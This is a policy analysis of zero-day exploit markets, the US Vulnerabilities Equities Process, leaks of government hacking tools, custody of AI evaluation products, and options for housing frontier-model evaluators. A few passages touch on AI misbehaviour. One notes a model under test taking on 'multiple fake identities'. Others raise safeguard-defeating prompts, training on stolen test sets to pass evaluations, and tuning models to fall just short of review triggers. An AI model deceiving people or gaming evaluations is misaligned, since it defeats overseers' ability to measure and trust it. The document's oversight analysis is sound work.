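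A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw for which no fix exists, usually because the maker doesn't know about it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to run a hidden program on someone's phone. Current phones have several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to link several exploits into a chain. Attackers can often use older flaws instead of zero-days because many people are slow to install fixes, so states need zero-days mainly for well-defended targets.

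### Own staff, contractors and brokers

| Source | Cost | Speed | Secrecy | In-house skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Salaries and training, whatever they find | Slow at first, faster once the team knows the target | Fewest people know | Grows with each project |
| Contractors | Salaries plus the company's overheads and profit | Quick to start if staff already have clearances | More people and networks to protect | Stays mostly with the company |
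| Brokers | A large mark-up | Immediate if the exploit already exists | The buyer may not know who found the flaw or who else has it | Little or none |

The best public account of these choices is *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council study that compares the United States and China. It draws on about 30 interviews, many with people who sell exploits or work for governments that buy them. Some of its recommendations would increase spending on the interviewees' work, so its criticism of US purchasing may be one-sided.

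Creating an exploit for a widely used product now takes 6 to 18 months, up from days or weeks in the early 2000s, because software makers have added many defences. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher might sell a flaw for $100,000 and the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million. Brokers can charge this much partly because few researchers know whom to approach in government. US contracts often require security clearances, approved premises and audited accounts, which small firms struggle to provide. These firms and foreign researchers often do the work anyway and sell it through intermediaries, so rules meant to protect secrecy can leave the government knowing less about its suppliers.

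Agencies' secrecy also wastes effort. Some won't tell suppliers what they want, so a supplier may spend months on an exploit that nobody buys. Others have bought a company's whole catalogue to hide which exploit they wanted. If another group turns out to have the same exploit, the buyer can't tell whether that group found the flaw independently or bought the exploit from the same broker.

How contracting affects a government's in-house skill depends on the contract. Some contractors place their staff in government research teams, where officials can learn from them. Others sell a finished tool without explaining how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, but said it had not bought the technical details of the method. A government that bought only test scores from an AI contractor would similarly lack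 the details of how the contractor got them.

Governments can't end this dependence quickly by hiring. Security experts estimated that thousands of people worldwide can find and exploit zero-days, but that only a few hundred could learn to do it well. New graduates usually need at least another year of training before they can produce anything they can sell. The NSA recognises 461 university cybersecurity centres but has certified only 21 of them to teach cyber operations. Most researchers also leave the field within a decade.

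China has more domestic hacking talent than the United States. Its ten biggest national hacking contests attract over 11,000 participants on average, while the main US government-backed contest attracts about 2,000. Local police forces and other agencies buy directly from small companies. One of these companies, iSoon, listed more than 56 government clients. Chinese agencies also worry less than American ones about detection, so they can use cheaper exploits and buy them faster. DeSombre Bernsen presents this as a competitive advantage, though it also means that more Chinese operations are discovered.

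China also obtains flaws through a rule that took effect in September 2021, which requires companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule also bans people from giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because its staff had reported a severe flaw in the Log4j software to the software's American maintainers before telling the ministry.

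Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that China's rules give the state first access to zero-days and probably sustain one of the world's largest reserves of them. The first conclusion follows fairly directly from the 48-hour reporting deadline, since software makers often need longer to prepare a fix. The second is a security company's inference about a secret stockpile. Turning reported flaws into reliable exploits still takes skilled people, so the rule supplements China's talent rather than replacing it.

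### How long a secret flaw lasts

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how soon someone else will find it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) took a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public.

The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after someone discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years. Once the researchers had a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to write an exploit. Exploits bought from outside lasted an average of only 1.4 years. This favours in-house work, though the bought exploits may also have been of different kinds.

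A rate of 5.7% is less reassuring for a whole stockpile than for a single flaw. If an agency holds 50 flaws and the discoveries are independent, the chance that outsiders find at least one within a year is

1 − 0.943^50 ≈ 95%

The true rate may also be higher. If flaws were lost at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13% of them each year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)), more than twice the 5.7% figure. Ablon and Bogart calculated the two figures in different ways, and the annual one depends heavily on how often the owner checks the stockpile. They also compared a single private collection with public information, so they couldn't count flaws that a rival government had found and kept secret. A Harvard study by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris from the same year used public bug records, mostly for browsers and phones, and estimated that 15–20% of flaws were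 independently found by someone else within a year.

Ablon and Bogart explain why a low rate of rediscovery could justify keeping flaws. If software contains many flaws, fixing one gives users little protection, because an attacker can find another. If flaws are rare and hard to find, an adversary is unlikely to find the same one. The counterargument is that even a small chance of rediscovery may be too high if the resulting attack could be severe, as with a flaw in a system that runs hospitals and power stations.

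These estimates come from a period when people did most of the searching. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. If rival governments, companies and criminals run similar models on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and those flaws will stay secret for less time. DeSombre Bernsen's interviews suggested that such collisions were already becoming more common in 2025.

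### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States decides which flaws to keep through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published the charter in November 2017. It gives seats on the review board to the budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Defense Department's representation includes the NSA, which also serves as the secretariat. The charter sets out these steps:

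1. An agency that learns of a new flaw unknown to the public submits it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one working day.
3. Members with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object. If any object, the agencies have seven working days to seek agreement.
4. If they can't agree, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary.
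5. A member that still disagrees can take the case to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to inform the maker within seven working days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reviews it every year.

The board weighs four groups of interests: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries. For defence, it asks how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether users would install a fix. For intelligence and law enforcement, it asks what the flaw would make possible and whether another method would work as well.

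A simplified version of the choice is to keep a flaw for another year only if

*V* > (*r* + *s*) × *H*

*V* is the flaw's value to the government over the year, *r* is the chance that an adversary finds it, *s* is the chance that someone steals it, and *H* is the harm that disclosure would have prevented. If *H* is $1 billion and there is no risk of theft, *V* would have to exceed $57 million to justify keeping the flaw at RAND's rate of rediscovery, or $150–200 million at the Harvard rate. A 5% risk of theft would add $50 million. The board can't measure most of these quantities this precisely, but the inequality shows that poor security weakens the case for keeping a flaw.

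The White House defended the process in 2017 by arguing that the government needs some secret capability to act against very skilled adversaries who might otherwise go undetected. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes a defender of the process who said "we have given up some really exquisite capabilities" to protect others. Some evidence suggests the stockpile is small. After a leak of NSA tools in 2016, Jason Healey and a class of graduate students at Columbia University estimated that the government kept only a handful of new flaws a year and held dozens in total, far fewer than many experts had assumed.

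Outsiders can't confirm this estimate. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) argues that the process lacks accountability, transparency and public trust. Critics cited by War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, want private-sector members, agreed standards for assessing flaws, shorter retention and more frequent reviews. The government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including ten it had considered in earlier years. It did not publish the number it kept.

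The exceptions may matter more than the board's membership. Under the charter, agreements with private companies or foreign partners can restrict what an agency submits for review, and DeSombre Bernsen reports that agencies can get waivers for urgent operations. The FBI said it could not submit the iPhone method because it didn't have the details. An agency that buys its tools can therefore avoid a review that would apply if its own staff had found the flaw.

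The number of flaws to review is a newer problem. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argues that the process must change because AI is expected to uncover a large number of them. Michael Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. Ten departments and agencies may discuss each flaw under the current process, which was designed for dozens of cases a year and probably could not handle thousands.

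### An agency that both uses and fixes flaws

An agency has a conflict of interest if one part of it benefits while a flaw stays unfixed and another part has a duty to get it fixed. The conflict exists even if everyone acts in good faith, because the agency's hackers can usually show what they would lose by disclosing the flaw, while the attacks that a fix would prevent are hypothetical.

The NSA has this conflict, and its role as the board's secretariat adds to it. In 2015 it said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, for more than five years before it warned Microsoft. A simple percentage would still count that case as a success, because the agency eventually disclosed the flaw.

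Combining the roles also has benefits, because people who attack systems know which flaws are dangerous and may find some that a purely defensive agency would miss. In January 2020 the NSA reported a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates and let Microsoft publicly name the agency as the source. Britain gives the defensive side more control. The head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees GCHQ's equivalent process, though the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

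AI testing creates the same conflict. A tester may discover a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, and an intelligence agency might want to use it on a foreign company's model instead of reporting it. A model under test may also find real zero-days. Even a civilian institute could be tempted to keep these secret, because an unpublished flaw makes an excellent test task and becomes less useful once later models can read about it. The institute could reduce the temptation by reporting every flaw to the software's maker at once and accepting that it will need new tasks. How much this conflict should count against choosing the NSA as lead tester is part of the wider question of where to house the evaluators.

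Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the US government had oversold Gold Eagle, its shared clearinghouse for software flaws, although it could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first. A clearinghouse that collects unfixed flaws is also useful to government hackers and an attractive target for foreign ones.

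### How governments lost their tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Some of the tools, in files dating from 2013, used flaws in Cisco's network equipment that Cisco still did not know about. How the group obtained the tools has never become public. After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw used by EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue in April.

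On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted many British hospitals. The United States later blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed in June, and the US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. It caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, but it also spread using stolen passwords, so the NSA's tools account for only part of the harm. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links the leak to the demands for openness that led to the charter.

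WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools in March 2017. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, had taken them about a year earlier, and a court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. A CIA task force found that he had stolen at least 180 gigabytes of data. Staff had shared administrator passwords and could see old files indefinitely, and the unit had no effective controls on removable drives. It had prioritised building new tools over protecting existing ones. The task force concluded that the agency might never have noticed the loss if WikiLeaks had not published the tools.

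In the most recent case, the head of the company unit that made the tools stole them. According to Lawfare, Peter Williams moved from Australia's signals-intelligence agency to industry and became general manager of Trenchant, the exploit business of the US contractor L3Harris. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* reports that he stole at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a broker whose customers include the Russian government. The components were meant only for the US government and selected allies. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025.

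Williams reportedly earned $1.3 million, while the thefts cost his employer $35 million. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*, he also charged the broker for technical support. SecurityWeek reports that he had blamed one of his own developers for a leak and fired him. His clearance and intelligence career did not prevent any of this, and his seniority probably helped him avoid suspicion.

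### Custody of elicitation products

Elicitation also produces things that would be dangerous to lose.

| Product | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | Use the added capability immediately |
| Hazardous training data | Give other models the same capability |
| Scaffold | Get more out of any suitable model |
| Task set with answers | Train a model to pass the test, or learn which attacks worry the government |
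| Records of successful runs | Repeat the steps that worked |

A software maker can respond to a leaked exploit with a fix, even if people install it late, but nobody can fix a leaked copy of a fine-tuned model that thieves run on their own computers. The files can also be small. If a team trains added weights equal to 0.1% of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, at two bytes each, they take up 5.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A thief could legally download the rest of the model. Added weights for a closed model are much less useful to someone who doesn't have the original, which is a good reason to leave them on the developer's computers.

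The danger of losing a model's weights depends on how much capability the elicitation added. OpenAI's extra training added almost nothing to gpt-oss's hacking ability, so losing those weights would have done little harm. A model that specialists had trained on unpublished pathogen research could be far more dangerous. An institute should therefore protect everything strictly until it has measured the gain, then relax the rules where the gain is small. Permanently applying the strictest rules to every file would slow the work and annoy staff, who may then look for ways around them.

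Deletion is the simplest protection. The CIA's old files could be stolen because the agency had kept them accessible. An elicitation team can usually delete fine-tuned weights after the final test and keep the scores, the hash and a description of the training. In the illustrated campaign, recreating the weights would cost about $0.5 million in computing, a modest price for not having to guard them for years. The team would still have to store the training data, preferably on a separate system that fewer people can access.

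A team has to keep using some of its products, because it needs its scaffold and tasks for the next model and long-serving staff learn from old runs. The Williams case supports requiring two people to approve any export of these files, including exports by the director, and having someone outside the management chain investigate leaks. Contractors should work on the government's computers where possible, because each copy on a company's network also has to be protected.

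The institute also needs a plan for thefts it fails to prevent. If someone steals a method for defeating a closed model's safeguards, the developer can change its defences, but only if the institute reports the loss quickly. That is harder if the institute never told the developer about the method. For an open-weight model, the institute can only warn the likely targets and help them prepare. This is a reason to create the most dangerous versions of such models only when the result could change a decision.

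## Where to house the evaluators

An elicitation team needs intelligence about attackers, cooperation from developers and secure storage for dangerous files, and few organisations can offer all three. Governments have five main options. They can set up a civilian institute inside an ordinary ministry, as Britain did, or give the job to a signals-intelligence agency such as the NSA. They can use a national laboratory or another federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), a privately run organisation that works almost entirely for its government sponsor under a long contract. They can accredit private evaluators and check their work. Finally, they can divide the tests among several of these bodies.

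The ratings below are judgements about the United States in 2026. Threat knowledge means knowledge of real attackers and their methods, and custody means protecting dangerous results from theft.

| Test | Civilian institute | Signals-intelligence agency | National laboratory or FFRDC | Accredited private evaluators | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat knowledge | Limited | Strong on states and hacking | Strong in weapons science | Limited | Strong if agencies share |
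| Technical depth | Strong but thin | Strong in hacking, unproven in elicitation | Mixed | Strong at a few firms | Strong |
| Hiring freedom | Low | Low | High | Highest | High |
| Speed | Good if funded | Unknown | Slower | Good once accredited | Depends on handovers |
| Developers' trust | High | Mixed | Untested | High | High for most tests |
| Independence | Exposed to politicians | Also a user of the models | Tied to its sponsor | Weak if developers choose and pay | Best, if bodies check each other |
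| Publication | Good when permitted | Poor | Sponsor decides | Contract decides | Good for unclassified tests |
| Custody | Fair | Strong, with serious lapses | Strong | Weak | Strong if secrets stay in one place |

### The civilian centre and the NSA in 2026

Until June 2026 the Commerce Department's centre, now CAISSI, was the main US body testing frontier models. Executive Order 14409 then gave the lead in cyber testing to national security officials. The order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified testing process together, but leaves the final "determination" to the NSA's director. The Commerce Department has a consulting role in designing the process but isn't among the bodies the director must consult about the determination.

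The order does not make clear whether this determination means setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model", deciding which models cross it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to mean both, and objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. A developer can decline to hand over a model, but the government can still apply the label without its consent. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained of "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The government has to share its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", and the order requires no report to the public or Congress.

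A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the civilian centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. The centre still published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Both models are Chinese, so the pause may have applied mainly to results about American models. In August, Congress began asking about the pause. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that by 8 November the centre had stopped publishing and still had no permanent head.

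According to two former officials cited in the same story, the centre's staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House would alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The optimists have a point, because the centre's main weakness in June was that nobody had to consider its findings. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government used export controls to take the model offline. The results apparently had little influence on that decision, which emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A direct line to the White House could get such findings heard. But it also lets officials see an unwelcome finding before anyone else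 does, which is much more dangerous when the centre can't publish.

Intelligence officials gained further influence in the autumn. On 4 October, the president set up a new body for AI policy, according to *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office oversees the NSA, leads it.

### Whether only the NSA has the people

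VandeHei reported in Axios on 6 December that the NSA occasionally slows down unreleased models. He also wrote, without naming the NSA, that "the administration" had rejected or pulled back several models. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime but did not name the models or explain the legal basis. The executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a rejection would have to rest on another law, such as export controls, or on informal pressure.

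VandeHei thinks the cooperation between government and industry is sensible. He says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them and to handle an encryption emergency. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters, some with code-breaking tools that no civilian body has.

The encryption emergency is the best argument for his view. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials about their progress towards breaking encryption, and the government asked them to pause this work. VandeHei was unsure whether all three had agreed, but *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that they had. The NSA was considering whether to demand to see any findings first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the possible rules include security clearances for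 sensitive cryptography work and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses.

Judging how close a model is to breaking a cipher requires people who know the best secret attacks, and many of those people work at the NSA. A civilian institute would probably miss things that an NSA mathematician would see at once. The same is true of tests that use undisclosed exploits or simulate a hostile state's networks.

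But these tests are only part of the job. A team that can break codes may not be able to fine-tune a frontier model or keep a reinforcement-learning run stable, and the NSA has published no results that would let outsiders judge whether it can. It also has no particular expertise in biology. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order concentrates on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, so moving all testing to the NSA would leave no agency clearly responsible for biological and chemical risks.

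The NSA's advantage in staff is partly the result of policy. The civilian centre could employ many more evaluators if it had the budget of its British counterpart, though it would still lack the NSA's secrets.

### What secrecy costs

Some secrecy is necessary, because a published exploit can help an attacker and published tasks soon stop being a good test. But secrecy also hides weak elicitation. The civilian centre published its methods for testing Chinese models, so outsiders know how many tokens it allowed and that it reported no fine-tuning. If an NSA team stopped its runs too early, nobody outside the classified system could notice.

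The NSA also has a stake in the models it tests. According to DiMolfetta, a national security directive in June told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA has reportedly tested whether Anthropic's Mythos could break into foreign networks. Early public release of such a model could help the target countries fix the flaws in their networks. An agency in this position might be tempted to delay a release for reasons unrelated to safety, or to go easy on a company whose model it needs. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either.

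The equities process for software flaws handles a similar conflict by giving other departments a vote, while the order on AI models provides only for consulting them.

Encryption makes the conflict sharper, because the NSA both breaks codes and advises Americans on which ones to use. In 2014 NIST moved to drop a random-number generator from its encryption guidance after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into it. Companies may therefore hesitate to give the agency a first look at every new attack. Keeping an attack secret may not stop others from finding it for long, either. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, so a foreign group could find them too. The companies said there was no immediate threat and that the newest standards, designed to resist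 quantum computers, were unaffected. The NSA does share some information about weaknesses, and had published its own warning and guidance that week.

A second team would be useful even if the public never saw its results. Suppose two teams test one model on 100 hacking tasks without sharing their methods. One team gets the model to solve *n*₁ tasks and the other gets it to solve *n*₂, with *m* tasks on both lists. If the two sets of successes are independent, the number of tasks the model can solve is roughly

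*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If one team finds 30 tasks the model can do and the other finds 20, with 12 in common, the estimate is 50. The teams have found 38 different tasks between them, so the model can probably do about 12 more that neither team has found. Easy tasks tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so 50 is better treated as a minimum. A single team cannot make this estimate and has to guess how much it missed. The method would work inside the classified system, provided both teams had the same access to the model.

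The government could also publish more without revealing its tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the attack exercises classified while publishing the measure that triggers a review, much as the government publishes the chip performance limits in its export controls. Developers would then know in advance whether a model was likely to trigger a review. A trigger based on capability, such as finishing a simulated network attack of a stated difficulty, would be better than one based on training compute, which misses the gains from elicitation. A developer might tune a model to fall just short of the trigger, so the government would need to keep the right to test models that don't meet it.

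Congress could ask for a regular confidential report to its intelligence committees rather than publication. The report could state how many models the government had tested, slowed and rejected, and why, and would not need to include any exploits.

### Britain's civilian institute

UK AISI belongs to a science and technology ministry, has no regulatory powers and can't stop a model's release, but it has close links with the intelligence agencies. It works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute's interim director, appointed in 2025, came from GCHQ. Transformer notes that Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. These links let the institute learn about real attackers and pass its findings to ministers, while most of its staff do work they can discuss with developers.

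The institute can also embarrass a company it depends on for access. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, mentions a UK AISI report in which an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities". Anthropic continued to give the institute access, which is good evidence that developers will tolerate a tester that publishes, at least when the tester is technically useful to them.

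It is hard to say how much of this success comes from the design, because the institute also has several times the US centre's budget and staff. If the US centre adopted the same structure but kept its present budget, it would probably still lag behind. Transformer adds that differences between the two systems of government may make the British model difficult to copy.

No law guarantees the British institute's independence or its right to publish, so a prime minister could silence it as quickly as the White House silenced CAISSI. The institute's reports also leave out what GCHQ learns from any tests of its own. As a civilian evaluator with intelligence support, the institute can do deep technical work and still publish much of it, but it has not yet had to handle anything as sensitive as the encryption findings.

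### Federally funded centres as assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed putting an outside assessor between developers and the NSA. The Pentagon would choose the assessor from federally funded research and development centres that already work on AI and cybersecurity: MITRE's national security centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors review cloud services for government use.

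The proposal has practical advantages. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and Pentagon contracts. They aren't bound by civil service pay scales, so they can hire specialists more easily. Their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

An assessor that is independent of developers may still depend on the government. The Pentagon would pick the assessor, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The NSA also sponsors one of the four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing, which does much of its work for the agency. That would make the center an awkward choice to check the NSA's judgement, however good its mathematicians are. The other three would be better, and a rule that no assessor may get more than a small share of its income from the NSA would remove the most obvious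 problem.

None of the four candidates has a public record of eliciting the full capabilities of a frontier model. A government should ask for a demonstration before it signs a contract, for example by having each candidate test the same open-weight model on a fixed budget and comparing the scores. This would be cheap, and the government could learn more from it than from a list of past projects.

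The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable. Whether it is depends on how the agencies arrange the work. The 30-day plan for a closed model left no spare days, so an assessor that waited for the NSA to finish would miss the deadline. Running its own tests alongside the NSA's would add little delay and make the two-team estimate possible.

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a new federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) under the Commerce Department. The FFRDC would develop measurement methods, study security risks and support export controls. It could recruit from the same pool as industry, which would fix the existing civilian centre's hiring problem without moving the work into the intelligence community. But setting up a new laboratory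 would take much longer than contracting with an existing one, and Commerce would still decide what the new laboratory could publish.

Some members of Congress have considered the Energy Department instead, which has national laboratories, weapons scientists and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Its laboratories are a natural place for tests involving nuclear secrets or classified biology, but they are less obviously suited to hacking tests because the most relevant knowledge of attackers is at the NSA.

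### Private evaluators and an independent clearinghouse

Private firms can pay market salaries and change their methods quickly. The usual objection is that the developer chooses and pays them. Commercial laboratories had the same conflict of interest when they took over security testing of computer products in the 1990s.

Developers generally want to keep this control. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, envisages developers bringing in assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to produce useful results. Some assessors would apply their own methods. Others would carry out "confirmation", which means examining how the developer ran its tests and whether the conclusions follow. Confirmation can catch careless work, but it doesn't elicit any further capabilities from the model. If the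 developer and the assessor have both overlooked a way to raise the score, the assessor will approve a test that is too weak.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. Developers wouldn't choose their auditors, so an auditor couldn't lose its next contract by reporting results that a developer disliked.

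Assigning evaluators to developers is the most valuable part of the plan, because accreditation alone would let developers choose the most lenient qualified firm. The opt-in fee is weaker, since a developer with something to hide could stay out. The clearinghouse would need to give developers an incentive to join, such as a rule that federal agencies buy only from participating companies.

Its designers also doubt that federal agencies can stay independent, citing recent Supreme Court decisions including *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. This is a reason to keep the technical judgement in private hands. But the federal government would also create the clearinghouse, and a president who could influence the testing centre could probably influence the body that accredits auditors. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity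 Policy* (2026) makes a broader complaint about cuts to agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests, and a new organisation would fix neither problem.

Private evaluators would also have few customers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a comment on a proposed framework that relies partly on private assessors, argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. That seems right for the deepest tests, because five customers can't support many firms with their own reinforcement-learning engineers and secure computers. Private auditors make more sense for checking paperwork, or for assessing the larger number of companies that build products on existing models.

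The same commentary warns that mandatory testing would have force only if the civilian centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The framework would require the centre to evaluate models before release, but the centre could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.

### Sorting the tests

Different tests need different evaluators, so a single home for all of them is unattractive. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing a developer for each evaluation in two steps. The first step identifies organisations with the skills, money, model access and clearances the evaluation requires. The second chooses among them based on speed, independence, and whether a public body could tell if the result was faulty.

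They work through three examples. A test of whether a model can give detailed help with advanced biological weapons may need classified information and deep model access, so they would have a government institute develop it in-house. A trial of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological information needs specialists but few secrets, so they recommend funding several outside groups and possibly requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for hacking tests that use only prompts and replies.

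The method for sorting tests has held up better than its third example, prompt-and-reply hacking tests. In early 2025 it was reasonable to think outside groups could develop these tests with little access. The strongest models now find real undisclosed flaws and may threaten encryption, so some hacking tests belong in the most secret category. The tests need to be sorted again as models improve.

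The memo is also mainly about who designs a test, and designing a test is easier to hand to someone else than running it. A question set can work for many models, but as Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge, developing elicitation methods for a specific model can require as much access as running the evaluation.

A recent benchmark shows both the strengths and limits of shared development. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests, had experts write the questions and tested about 30 models on them. The models averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. Many identified possible harmful uses of a question but still answered it.

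Scale kept the questions private so that models couldn't train on them, and it was able to publish results in October, when the centre's own reports had stopped. But the partnership began in February 2025 and took 20 months to produce its first benchmark. Testing a model on a set of questions also reveals little about what fine-tuning or a good scaffold would bring out. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, and a government should know who owns a company that holds its secret test questions.

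For the United States, the following division would use each body for what it does best:

| Work | Lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking encryption, and attacks with secret exploits | NSA | It has the classified knowledge and computers |
| Weapons tests with classified data | National laboratories, with the civilian centre | They have the scientists and secure buildings |
| Simulated networks, fine-tuning and long runs without secret data | Civilian centre | It can publish methods and results |
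| Question sets and trials with volunteers | Universities and companies under public contracts | Several groups can repeat the work |
| Checking developers' own tests | Accredited auditors, with a clearinghouse assigning the jobs | Routine reviews would swamp a small public team |

Budd asked for something similar in June. He praised the NSA's expertise but urged the White House to let the agency work alongside the civilian centre and to publish the centre's research where possible. Unlike a classified assessment, published research can warn businesses about a model's flaws. Budd pointed out that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had alerted American businesses to security weaknesses in models they might otherwise have used.

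Dividing the work has drawbacks. Developers won't want to negotiate with five bodies or give each of them a copy of a model, so the civilian centre should arrange access for all five in a single agreement. The centre already has agreements with the leading companies, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. Every extra tester also increases the risk of theft, but auditors who only review a developer's methods don't need the weights, and the NSA can keep its most dangerous results on its own computers.

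Handovers could also lead to unnecessary secrecy. If the civilian centre passes an alarming finding to the NSA, the agency may classify everything, including the parts that were safe to publish. A written rule could limit classification to exploits, intelligence sources and hazardous technical details. The centre could then still report the model's general level of ability and the budget and methods used to test it, after a delay if companies needed time to fix flaws.

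The NSA's director could continue to propose which models count as covered, since the agency will often have the best information. A second team should repeat part of the testing before the designation becomes final, and the developer should be able to see the general grounds for it and respond. If the two teams disagreed, the national cyber director could decide. This would take some power from the NSA without exposing its secrets.

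In June, the House science committee advanced a bill that would write the civilian centre into law, Roll Call reported. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. A larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would move the centre elsewhere within the Commerce Department and have it license private organisations to audit developers, though developers would not have to follow the auditors' advice.

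Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. On the evidence of 2026, it also needs the right to publish without White House approval, and officials who restrict or clear a model should have to explain in writing how they used the centre's results. These two requirements matter more than which department houses the centre.
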